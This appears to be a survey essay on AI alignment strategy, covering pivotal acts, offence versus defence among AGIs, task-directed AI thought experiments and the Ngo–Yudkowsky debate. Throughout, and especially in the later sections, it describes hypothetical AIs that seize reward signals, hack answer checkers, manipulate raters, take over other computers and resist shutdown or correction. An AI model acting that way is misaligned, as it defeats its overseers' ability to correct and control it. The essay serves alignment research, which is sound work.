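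Christiano agreed that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a hard policy to carry out and that countries have failed at easier ones. But he put the odds of ordinary politics restricting powerful computers higher than the odds Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving at all. He argued that someone would need extreme confidence about the details of politics to prefer getting the same restrictions through overwhelming AI power, and he did not think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to have it. A worldwide halt secured by treaty might well count as a pivotal act under Yudkowsky's definition, so here they disagree mainly about whether a pivotal act requires an AGI.

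### Weak acts, one at a time or together

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that building something perfectly safe, such as a sponge, does not prevent a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. His stock example of such a competitor is Facebook's AI laboratory. When people ask why developers don't use AI only for some harmless task, he answers either that the task takes more powerful thinking than they suppose or that completing it would not stop the competitor.

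A "pivotal weak act" is one that an AI could carry out while too weak to be a threat, but that would still keep every other AGI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky says that nobody has named one because none exists. He argues that the people a team needs to stop don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the team. If the team could stop them itself, it would not have to wait for AI. It therefore needs a system that can do things the team could not work out for itself, and such a system would not be weak enough to be safe. He mocks the idea of having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which he thinks would be cool but would stop nobody.

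This reasoning works against any single clever trick, but it leaves out the amount of work an AI could do. An AI no cleverer than a competent engineer can do things that no human team could if a hundred thousand copies of it can run cheaply. For example, no team could search all the world's important software for flaws, mainly because it would take too many hours. Yudkowsky would reply that the skills needed for a large task carry over to tasks nobody wanted the AI to do.

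Christiano called the whole notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He thought aligned AI could shorten the dangerous period in three ways. It could advance alignment research, so that fewer developers fail on their first attempt. It could demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, so that more developers agree to wait. And it could use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth, meaning opportunities that nobody has taken yet. For example, it could fix badly secured computers and take the easy profits before a rogue AI could exploit them.

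No single improvement has to be decisive. If each of twenty improvements removes a tenth of the remaining risk, together they leave about 12 per cent of the original risk (0.9²⁰). In his search for a pivotal weak act, Yudkowsky considers whether each measure would be enough by itself, and all twenty would fail that test.

Small improvements can add up to enough only if they arrive in time. Christiano predicted that AI would help with research in small ways long before it became catastrophically dangerous, and that by the time it could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. AI research may already have reached that point. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably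 accounts for most of the speedup (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

So Christiano was right that large contributions to research would come before catastrophe. It is less clear whether alignment has gained as much as capability. One participant in a 2026 debate over *AGI Ruin* argued that it has not. The participant's reasons were that companies' own reports give less assurance about each new model than about the last, and that their methods for detecting misalignment work partly because the models are not yet good at hiding it.

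### Whether good AIs could defend against bad ones

A commenter defending Yudkowsky's view considered a world where, five years after the invention of AGI, people can build aligned systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones. The commenter thought people would still have to perform a pivotal act immediately or die, which follows only if attacking is much easier than defending.

Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) makes the fullest case that a pivotal act is needed. It starts from the hopeful assumption that powerful, well-behaved AGIs exist, and concludes that in many situations they would still fail to protect people from a bad one. One reason is that attacking is easier than defending. An attacker can choose a single means of attack, such as a disease that spreads before anyone notices, while the defender has to protect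 everyone from every disease. Another is that people may not allow a good AGI to act quickly and widely, since they cannot be sure that it is good, while a bad AGI will act without permission. Defenders also have limited resources, which they must divide between fighting existing bad AGIs and preventing new ones.

Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. That left him with drastic options: forcibly preventing anyone from creating an AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible (they would not accept correction or shutdown), or building a defence system on a massive scale. Byrnes comes close to Yudkowsky's conclusion without assuming that alignment fails for the leading developer.

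A commenter on his post expected AI to improve attack and defence equally, leaving the balance about where it is now. The commenter also thought an AGI's power would be roughly proportional to the computing power used to train it, so a small malicious group would start far behind.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a widely read scenario in which AI takes over within a few years. He argued that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then. Buterin is right that forecasters who assume the attacker has a far more advanced economy than today's must assume the same for the defender. But he also assumes that the second-strongest AI is on people's side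 and that they let it into their buildings, which is where Byrnes expected trouble.

Later writers added that defenders have to obey the law while attackers don't, and that an attacker who wins decisively in one area can break the defences in all the others. If defenders have a 95 per cent chance of holding each of ten independent areas, they have only about a 60 per cent chance of holding all ten. The writers therefore recommended several layers of defence in each area, so that an attack has to get through every layer, but still judged the overall balance uncertain.

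The danger can arise even if AI is aligned. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd assumed that developers succeed in making AGIs that follow orders, and that many people then acquire one. He compared the result to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better by cooperating. This game is played only once, because the first to attack, after secretly improving its AGI, probably wins. One vicious owner could therefore cause a disaster while better people hope for peace. Herd later added that the first groups to control AGI would therefore probably attempt a pivotal act, even if it was risky. His argument assumes that attackers win, rather than that a misaligned AGI kills everyone, so anyone who thinks defenders can stop attacks will reject it.

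### Whether one act would reach everyone or buy much time

Even if the world needs a pivotal act, a single act might not be enough. It would have to reach every project that could build a dangerous AGI, including secret and government projects. Burning all GPUs would leave behind the stored weights of existing models, the factories that make new chips, and the people who know how to use both. An AGI would have to keep destroying chips for years or hand the job to an institution that could do it. Yudkowsky acknowledges part of this difficulty when he warns that a team might stop Facebook, only for "some eager open-source collaborative" to destroy the world a year later.

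Governments would also resist, because the power needed to restrict everyone's computers would let a laboratory dictate a new world order, and states would see that as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over in secret and how effectively governments would respond. He also called such plans toxic, an objection to the harm that intending a pivotal act does even if nobody carries one out.

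In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, one writer granted that the act reaches everyone and asked how much time it would provide. A shutdown removes pressure from competitors, but the writer argued that the people in control afterwards still face "internal time pressure". In one scenario, someone called Dave launches a limited AI with the approval of the UN Security Council. The AI permanently shuts down every competing project and guarantees that designers will succeed in giving a later AI whatever goal they choose. Internal pressure still forces people to launch a sovereign very soon, so they have little time to choose its goal.

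Most of the candidate goals in this scenario are good, but one has a flaw that nobody has noticed. That goal is to maximise the sum of everyone's utility functions, after rescaling them to have the same variance. An AI with this goal would build a successor that gently persuades people to accept a shrinking population, and over a few dozen generations humanity would die out contentedly. Dave's AI cannot warn anyone, because he designed it to stay out of discussions about goals. The designers have added a simulated mind with veto power as a final check, but it is too anxious to object to anything. People have to find the flaw themselves before the deadline.

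The author originally used the term "pivotal act" in the title. One commenter objected that an act is pivotal only if it gains ample time. Another cited Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers as a counterexample. The author then changed the title to refer to shutting down competing projects.

The scenario assumes the internal pressure without showing that it is likely. But MIRI's strategy depended on a long, stable period in which humanity could work out what it wanted. Stopping every competitor provides that period only if the people who control the AI can also wait.

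## An AI built to carry out one limited task

If stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI requires a powerful AI, its developers need a way to make it do just that job. MIRI proposed task-directed AI, which follows a series of human orders of limited scope. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can achieve as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because every further paperclip, anywhere and at any time, counts as an improvement.

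Some goals only look like tasks. Suppose Mickey Mouse tells the enchanted broom to have the cauldron at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm. The order concerns one cauldron and has a deadline, and the top score of 1 is easy to reach. But an expected-utility maximiser will still keep pouring until the deadline, because it can always find a plan π that takes more effort and scores a little higher:

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

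The order becomes a task if the broom instead accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and stops. But an end point alone does not make the order safe. The broom might still choose to flood the workshop, since a flood also fills the cauldron, and the rule does not cover what the broom does after 1 pm.

### Four advantages over a sovereign

Arbital's case for task-directed AI compares it with a sovereign. A task-directed AI can ask its users questions before and during the job. This helps only if the AI notices ambiguities, chooses which questions are worth a person's time, and asks them without manipulating the answer.

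Designers can also limit the AI's abilities. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, whereas a task-directed AI needs only enough power to carry out its orders. Arbital's *Limited AGI* gives the principle "don't run the search", meaning that it is safer for an AI never to look for a certain kind of plan than to look and be trusted to return a harmless one. But designers could not separately limit a general intelligence's skill with cars and its skill with planes, because both come from the same general machinery. Greater ability is also useful for almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress the drive towards it in many parts of the system. One proposed limit is a ban on modelling human minds, which Yudkowsky applied to his brain-uploading genie.

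The third advantage is that once the task is done, more effort brings no further gain, so the AI has no reason to keep gathering resources. The fourth is that a safe task, while still hard to describe, may take much less explanation than everything people value. For example, someone who orders a cure for cancer must explain that it should not kill the patients or cause other serious harm.

A limited task makes each advantage possible, but designers still have to achieve it. Yudkowsky therefore advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, list every problem they find, and then check which ones a particular task-directed design makes easier. He feared that people who started with tasks would overlook some problems.

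### "Just paint all cars pink"

The standard example is an order to paint every car on Earth pink and do nothing else. Like "burn all GPUs", it requires the AI to find and change every object of one kind while leaving everything else alone, but it raises no deep moral question. An AI could satisfy the wording by filling the galaxy with tiny pink cars. It could paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car. Or it could paint the cars white and shine pink light on them, because white paint is cheaper.

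The users first have to communicate the goal to the AI. If they hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and say "do this", the AI receives only a pattern of pixels. It might conclude that it should get more pink pixels into its camera, or make people take more pictures of cars.

Feedback can also mislead the AI about its task. Suppose one person holds up strawberries and other objects, and a second person presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The goals "strawberry" and "whatever makes the second person press the button" fit the training equally well. An AI with the second goal could study that person and find ways to get the button pressed without any strawberries. Coincidences in the data cause similar confusion. If every photograph of a camouflaged tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an empty forest on a cloudy one, an AI may learn to detect sunshine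 instead of tanks. Ideally, it would notice that two simple rules fit the pictures and ask which one the users meant.

Then the AI has to stop. It should not leave behind molecular machines that keep copying themselves, or build a second AI that paints the cars and then goes on to paint the rest of the galaxy. Telling it to keep its overall effect on the world small might help, but the task itself requires changing more than a billion cars in a way their owners will notice.

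An AI assigned to paint cars pink must also avoid harming people while it works. It shouldn't shoot people who stand in its way, run them over by accident, or use poisonous paint to save money. A human painter wouldn't need to be told this, but a machine that ranks plans only by the number of pink cars won't rule out such plans unless it has learned to or someone has built in the restrictions.

The users also need an abort command, which must stop any machines the AI has built as well as the AI itself. The AI should not improve itself or take control of resources the job does not require, and it should ask before it develops a new technology. The limit on resources conflicts with instrumental convergence, because extra resources would nearly always help with the painting.

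Few of the requirements on this list are specific to cars. A team that could meet them all for the task of painting cars pink would have solved much of the problem for more useful tasks, which is why researchers study such a silly example.

### Burritos and conservative concepts

One way to avoid listing every possible harm is to keep the AI close to examples that people have already approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the idea with a guessing game. Someone has a rule in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules match these answers, and they differ greatly in how much else they let in:

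| Rule | Numbers that fit |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

Ordinary machine learning favours something like the first rule, which is the simplest but also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are nothing like the examples in other respects. A conservative concept is a simple rule that admits as little as possible, such as the second or third. The last rule is too strict because it admits only the examples themselves.

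The same article applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its designers show it five burritos and five other objects. If it learns the simplest rule that separates them, nothing rules out botulinum toxin, because none of the ten objects contained any. The designers can add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a bad example, but the AI may still use ricin, and if they add ricin, it may use radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, they would not have to think of every poison, because the AI's burrito would have to resemble the five example burritos in most respects, and none of those was poisonous. The concept has to apply to the burritos themselves rather than to their images, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

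An AI can choose its methods conservatively too. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could assemble one from molecules. If only an unusual method will work, it can flag the method for a person to check.

A reader suggested that this was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for wrongly accepting things (false positives). Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives. He worried that the training examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. A penalty calculated from those examples can't help with that, because a poison that isn't among them never produces an error.

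Conservatism makes failures less extreme, but not acceptable. Instead of covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, an AI told to produce smiles might give people heroin, an existing drug that already makes people smile, and have them breed in the usual way to supply more faces. A powerful AI might also search all the options that count as conservative and find the one that is dangerous. Conservatism is also poorly suited to the plan's purpose. Unlike making a burrito, uploading a human brain has never been done, so nearly every important step would be unusual. The AI would have to flag them all, and its users would have to judge technology they had never seen.

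Christiano (2016) thought designers should leave conservatism to the AI. He felt hopeless about getting it to generalize the word "burrito" as intended from examples alone, so he preferred to define a burrito as whatever an actual judging process would accept, given enough time. An AI rewarded by this judge would learn for itself that it does best with food that is definitely a burrito. Yudkowsky asked what would stop the AI from seizing control of the reward signal, or from using a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of.

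Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the cook. If it checks 1 per cent of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computing power on each one as the cook did, and the checks increase the total computing power used by only half. He didn't think asking such a judge for a verdict was enough, and he said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. His arithmetic also works best for things that an AI makes many times. A pivotal act happens once, so someone would have to check it rather than rely on sampling.

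### Two identical strawberries

Yudkowsky's test of control over a powerful AI is the strawberry problem. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical cell for cell but not molecule for molecule, and then do nothing else. In an interview published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he explained that the copying is clearly physically possible but forces the AI to invent sophisticated biotechnology. The task also involves no moral dilemma, so any difficulty comes from controlling the AI rather than from deciding what is good.

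Several drastic measures would be convenient for the AI, such as building other superintelligences to help, preventing people from shutting it down, or putting giant fortresses around the strawberries to keep them on the plate. Yudkowsky thought that getting the strawberries without destroying the universe was "already 90% of the work, if not 99%" of alignment.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares described what each part of the order tests. Copying the cells shows that the AI is capable. Making strawberries, rather than something else, shows that people can direct it. Doing nothing else shows that it is corrigible, or that it understands very well what people mean by leaving things alone. Like Yudkowsky, Soares thought aiming an AGI at anything was harder than deciding where to aim it, and wanted the first AGIs to have simple, limited goals.

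Yudkowsky's estimate is in tension with the case for tasks. If the strawberries contain 99 per cent of the difficulty, choosing a task over a sovereign makes the problem only slightly easier. In an earlier discussion on Arbital, he allowed some chance that a sovereign is only 1 per cent harder to build than a cautious genie, but he thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder.

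Critics on an alignment forum found the test unnatural. One argued that even a well-aligned AI would fail, because it would care about people and would not stand idle while 1.8 of them died every second. This critic also doubted that training could produce a sophisticated mind that makes one strawberry and then stops, because the habits of thought that led it to make the first would lead it to make another. The critic suggested that an AI that fills the future with dogs might be easier to build.

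Another reader pointed out that "nothing else" can't be literally true, since the atoms have to come from somewhere. A defender of the test suggested putting all the materials in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and requiring the AI not to steer events outside it. The reader preferred a test in which a robot enters a stranger's home and makes coffee. The defender replied that a far less intelligent machine could do that, and that people could easily supervise every step.

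Making the strawberries may also require less intelligence than Yudkowsky assumed. One forum writer guessed that a thousand researchers could do it in a hundred years by growing simplified strawberries under tightly controlled conditions and correcting the growth with light. A reader doubted this, arguing that tiny differences between cells grow quickly and would need constant correction. If the writer is right, an AI could make the strawberries through a lot of ordinary research, which people could follow more easily than a sudden breakthrough.

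### Whether the AI has to ask

One of the main advantages of a task-directed AI, or "genie", is that it can ask people questions. Christiano argued that it could do almost as well by predicting their answers. Any genie that is safe when people supervise it can become a "pseudo-genie" with one change. Whenever the original would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the person's answer and acts as if it had received it.

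The reason for the change was the number of human decisions a genie requires. A person must make every medium-term or long-term decision, and if people need advice from other AIs to make one, those AIs require human decisions too. If each decision requires three more, the fifth level of additional decisions alone contains 243.

Christiano's weak claim was that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if the original genie would have done so or if it predicts someone's answer wrongly. His strong claim was that, as long as the person behaves sensibly, a wrong prediction leads to catastrophe only if it is obviously and badly wrong. For instance, the AI needs no subtle knowledge of human values to predict that users would not give an order that leads to their own deaths. Smaller errors would have the AI briefly doing something people don't quite want, rather than pursuing an alien goal with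 great skill. He set aside the problem that the AI might believe it was in a simulation where something hostile was about to take the user's place.

Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted the weak claim, but doubted that the AIs worth building would predict people reliably at the most critical moments. He objected to the strong claim with a story about ten barrels that a person can see into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but that barrel holds white balls. The person would call this an obvious blunder, although nothing in the AI's data suggested that the tenth barrel was different. The contents of the barrels stand for the parts of human judgement that an AI cannot work out from what it already knows.

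In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person makes some vital remark about once in every hundred rounds of instructions. An AI that always predicts the likeliest response will predict silence every time, so the remark never comes. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would see by the hundredth round that the remark was overdue. But he thought an AI with only a partial understanding of people could still miss it, especially if things got worse gradually and there was no final round. An AI that drew its predictions at random, in proportion to their likelihood, would avoid the simplest version of this problem, but it would still need to estimate those likelihoods correctly.

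These examples reflected a broader disagreement about how readily small structural flaws add up to disaster. Yudkowsky expected an AI that seeks approval to find a proposal that would kill its users but that they would approve by mistake. The AI's correct prediction of their approval would not prevent this. He compared a safe superintelligence to a space shuttle, which one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy. Christiano thought such flaws were less likely to lead to disaster.

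Christiano's objection about the burden of consulting people is strongest for AIs that make countless decisions throughout the economy, and weaker for a pivotal act. A team that carries out one operation can answer many questions, and a pseudo-genie that consults people only 1 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of not asking about any particular decision, including the most dangerous one. Designers could make it ask more often when the stakes are high, but it would then have to recognise those decisions, just as the original genie does.

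The two also disagreed about how to meet the requirements for painting cars. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano proposed treating nearly all of them as one learning problem. The AI would take "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which steps its user would approve, and learn to avoid large side effects because people reject plans that have them. He noted that hand-written solutions had usually done worse than learned ones, and that experiments could show which requirements were hard to learn. Yudkowsky feared that the decisive experiment would come too late, since success with simple systems might not carry over to a superhuman one. He was happy for people to try both approaches in parallel.

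Language models have since supported Christiano's point that a system can learn a great deal about what people mean without a separate rule for each poison. Soares was not reassured. He wrote that a model can learn to answer moral questions as well as any others, but that this is little evidence of what a much more capable system will pursue.

### Whether human values are easier to specify

A forum critic questioned the assumption that a narrow task is easier to specify than an agent's whole set of values. The critic thought "the utility function of a given agent" was a natural mathematical concept that should have a fairly short definition, so designers could give an AI this definition, point it at a person and let it work out that person's values. The instruction "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is less simple than it sounds, because "undesirable" is complicated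 to define.

Yudkowsky replied that if people had a utility function and researchers knew what it was, they wouldn't need coherent extrapolated volition. In practice, researchers would have to work out what people want in situations nobody has experienced, using data from AIs too weak to be dangerous. A stronger AI could fool the people who rated its answers, or physically take those people apart. He thought working out what people want would be much harder than training an AI to accept correction. The critic proposed having the AI infer the values of the people who existed before it was switched on, because nothing it did later could change what those people had valued.

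Another participant accepted that the task might be harder to define, but thought nobody would have time to get an AI to extrapolate humanity's wishes, because the first developers might have only a year or two before someone else destroyed the world. The participant also thought a rushed attempt that was 95 per cent right would carry a far greater risk of vast suffering than a limited AI with the same flaw.

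This participant suggested avoiding the word "undesirable" by restricting what the AI thinks about. It might consider only a particular five cubic feet of space, and ignore people and itself. A third participant objected that an AI building molecular machines in a small cube, while ignoring everything outside it, could give off as much heat as a nuclear weapon. The participant who made the suggestion also wanted to limit the AI's intelligence, and perhaps put the cube in Antarctica or on the Moon, but did not know what research could give people such control over an AI's thoughts.

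The critic is right that people cannot say which side effects matter without referring to their values. But a task-directed AI can err on the side of caution. Yudkowsky had pointed out to Christiano that it could avoid needless effects and report any large ones it expects, even if nobody minds some of them. This takes much less knowledge of human values than deciding exactly which effects are harmful without human review.

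### The temptation to give another order

According to Arbital, the obvious disadvantage of a task-directed AI is that it tempts its users to use it selfishly. A sovereign tempts people mainly during development, when they may not yet have special power over everyone else. The temptation of a task-directed AI lasts for as long as it runs, because a person who orders it to stop dangerous AI projects can later order something more selfish.

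Well-meaning users are at risk too. Participants in a later forum discussion worried that AIs could give people power faster than their moral judgement could develop. Users might ask for help with an ethical question and receive an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. One participant thought the danger would be small if competent, careful people used the AI for a pivotal act that prevented such problems. Another replied that the outcome would depend just as much on those people's judgement, however good it was.

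The first participant also gave an example of a pivotal order, beginning "Give me the ability to shut-down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future". An AI might finish this task in a week, and the person who gave the order would then hold that power for years.

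## Why a narrow task still calls for strong pursuit of a goal

Carrying out a narrow order can take very general abilities. Painting every car pink, for instance, would take skill in manufacturing, transport and dealing with owners who object. Yudkowsky has argued that a narrow order does little to limit what an AI must be able to do or how persistently it must pursue the result.

### Red cars and blue cars

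Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that drives red cars very well. Even if its developers trained it only on red cars, it could drive blue ones with a few changes at most, because steering, braking and reading the road are the same in both. He generalises this in the eighth point of his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, where he says that the methods training finds most easily for problems people want solved also work on problems people would rather leave unsolved.

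This argument is about what a system is able to do, and Yudkowsky allowed that developers might build one that can drive blue cars but refuses to. He also thought a system that could drive only red cars was possible in principle, but he did not expect ordinary training to find it first. By the same reasoning, an AI that can design molecular machines for one approved purpose can design them for others, so its safety depends on its refusing to do so.

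In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how far this reasoning goes in a written conversation that Soares moderated. Yudkowsky argued that a hard problem contains many subproblems, and that training tends to find one set of general methods for all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. He described these methods as a kind of search for actions whose predicted results score highly. Mathematicians search in this way when they prove a small theorem because it will help with a larger one. Evolution rewarded people for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could later build nuclear power plants, even though evolution had never rewarded anyone for doing so.

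Yudkowsky thought that searching for actions that achieve a goal is dangerous in itself, even without human-like desires. He asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but if killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, it will output actions that kill them.

### Ngo's replies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs would be very hard for people. He was more hopeful about an earlier period, when AIs could do most of the research but could not yet seize power. His candidate for a pivotal act was to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. This requires an AI that is better than people at research but much less "agentic", meaning it has fewer large-scale motives and is less able to pursue them for long.

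Ngo argued that humans are a poor guide to whether an AI could excel at science without being as good at gaining power. Humans evolved in harsh surroundings and competed for power within their tribes. Their genes passed on so little knowledge that each generation had to relearn nearly everything, which favoured general learning ability. An AI trained on mathematics would have none of this history. Evolution had also done very little to adapt human brains to science, so Ngo expected an AI to match Einstein at science well before it matched people at gaining power. The language model GPT-3 seemed to fit his view, since it could do some reasoning but lost track of what it was doing over long runs.

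Yudkowsky accepted the differences but thought GPT-3 had mostly memorised shallow patterns, and he doubted that making such models larger would be enough to produce AGI. He told Ngo that people who don't know what research and conquest have in common will overestimate how far either can advance without the other. Ngo answered that ignorance also makes people lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would too readily assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

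Ngo treated most of the worrying traits as matters of degree. Analysing a file of particle collider results takes much less understanding of how to influence the world than running a company does. He suggested training agents on experiments that last hours or days, so that they would lose coherence if anyone ran them for a month. Yudkowsky considered such a limit a sensible precaution, but not enough to make the system safe. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) that still worked on passages of about 4,000.

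Ngo also wanted to separate planning from acting. He imagined an AI that receives a hypothetical situation and writes down a plan for it, without trying to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but said someone could make it dangerous just by entering the real situation as the hypothetical one. Ngo asked whether training could get a planner to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of molecular machines that spends 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

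Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about obedience. Ngo thought an AI could acquire obedience as a goal as readily as the goal of making paperclips. If developers rewarded obedience in enough examples, it might become about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but Ngo thought obedience of that strength would be a good starting point. Yudkowsky expected hard training to produce traits that merely coincide with obedience in the training examples. He also thought rules were a clumsy substitute for goals, because in a complicated world it takes a vast number of rules to match what one goal and a good model of the world can achieve.

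Ngo's broadest criticism was that Yudkowsky put too much trust in one very abstract idea. All people can plan, but their goals, reasoning styles and the rules they respect vary greatly with culture. Early AGIs might likewise surpass people while falling short of the ideal planner in ways their developers had encouraged. Yudkowsky replied that such departures from the ideal already start to fade in people as able as Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, and that a pivotal act would require more than human ability.

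This last point depends on which act would be enough. Ngo said that his ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific, and that the whole framing "builds in doom by default". He suggested monitoring AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without fearing a secret race, or giving world leaders evidence alarming enough to make them slow down. Yudkowsky thought governments would never accept enough monitoring. He considered an AI that produced evidence persuasive enough to do this to be a superhuman manipulator, which is among the hardest kinds of AI to align.

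Yudkowsky expected others to catch up before developers found a safe design, though he did not claim that one was impossible. He admitted several times that he didn't know how to convey why he thought the abilities were so closely linked. Readers who don't share his intuition have to judge it by its predictions or look for a more explicit argument.

### From hard research to a dangerous goal

Researchers at MIRI, speaking for themselves, set out such an argument in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). They argue that when an AI does research on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, only a tiny fraction of the possible courses of action would succeed. People can describe the result they want but not the steps, as when someone orders a cake without supplying a recipe. The work also involves many different obstacles that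 nobody has faced before.

Preparing an answer to every possible obstacle would take far too much computation, so an AI does better to work toward the desired outcome and look for a way around each obstacle when it appears. The researchers conclude that an AI capable of such work will be roughly goal-directed.

They distinguish goals about outcomes from constraints on behaviour. Let *A* stand for what the AI does early on, *S* for the later state of the world, and *G* for whether the AI has met its goal. For a pure outcome goal,

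P(*G* | *S*, *A*) = P(*G* | *S*)

so anyone who knows how things turned out learns nothing more about success from what the AI did. For a pure constraint, such as never telling a lie,

P(*G* | *S*, *A*) = P(*G* | *A*)

and later events make no difference. Many tasks combine the two, as chess combines rules about legal moves with the aim of checkmate. The researchers expect the outcome goal to drive most of the problem-solving.

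The AI must also learn during the job. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate quantities that are hard to calculate. An AI doing comparable work would need skills it didn't learn in training. It would have to choose most of these skills itself, because waiting for people to choose would slow it to roughly human speed. By the end of the project, it would differ from the system its developers tested at the start.

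Developers would train such an AI by rewarding and penalising its behaviour, and this feedback can fit several goals equally well, as it did with the strawberries and the button. Suppose they penalise a puzzle-solving AI whenever it hacks the program that checks its answers. It may come to value honest solutions, or it may form the false belief that hacking doesn't work and later discover its mistake. If they penalise an AI for stealing, it may still have the goal "make money", along with a separate reflex against anything resembling theft, which it could get round by hiring someone else to steal. Training might also give a chess program a habit of keeping its bishops far apart, but the habit would disappear when the program searched more deeply and found better moves.

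Persistence makes such a mistake dangerous. An AI with the wrong goal might do little harm if it gave up easily, but one that can get around unforeseen obstacles can also get around people who try to correct it. The researchers accept that an AI could want to solve one problem and then want nothing else. But they expect a trained goal to have many parts, and doubt that developers can keep every part within the narrow range the researchers call "safely bounded but still able to do hard tasks".

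The argument is most convincing about persistence, since it is hard to see how anyone could finish years of original research without it. The step about training is weaker because it shows that many unintended goals fit the same behaviour, but not how often training produces them. The researchers limit their conclusion to AIs built with current methods, and say an error in one of the sections could plausibly change that conclusion dramatically.

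### Telling an obstacle from an order

A task-directed AI must reliably keep pursuing its task when something unexpected gets in the way. It must be equally reliable in not extending the task, even when an extension would help. The first trait makes the second harder to maintain because limits, like obstacles, lower the chance of success.

Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its job on the computers its users provided, and a 99 per cent chance if it also takes over other people's. If it judges plans only by whether the job gets done, an order to stay off other people's computers lowers its chance of success by nine percentage points, just as a power cut might. The users want it to find a way round the power cut but obey the order. As it gets better at getting round obstacles, it will also find more ways round its orders.

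In notes on the debate, Soares compared a powerful plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. The plan has to refocus the beam through fog and redirect it around mirrors. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like adding a mirror, so people need a plan that corrects for every interference except theirs. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy and said it showed why accepting shutdown conflicts with what makes a plan powerful.

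Soares later explained why he expected the limits to fail first. In his example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. Its abilities then begin to extend to fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, but its restraint does not. Soares argued that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and getting results, while nothing comparable pushes an AI towards the limits its developers had in mind. He compared this to human evolution, which gave people appetites that used to lead to offspring, until people became clever enough to understand reproduction and invented condoms. He acknowledged that developers, unlike evolution, can foresee such failures and adjust the training.

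Making the limit part of the goal can ease the conflict, because persistence then protects the limit. A builder who cares about the budget, for example, will work hard to stay within it. But an AI may also work too hard to protect a limit. If it must ensure that its machines never hurt anyone, it could decide to evacuate the town where it is using them, when its users only wanted it to be careful in its own conduct.

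### Mathematics as a test

After the debate, Ngo challenged a similar argument about an AI that is told to cure cancer. He pointed out that the same argument could be made about winning a chess game, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. It clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too, so he asked what makes curing cancer different. One reply was that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the rest of the world. Another participant admitted that nobody knows where the threshold lies.

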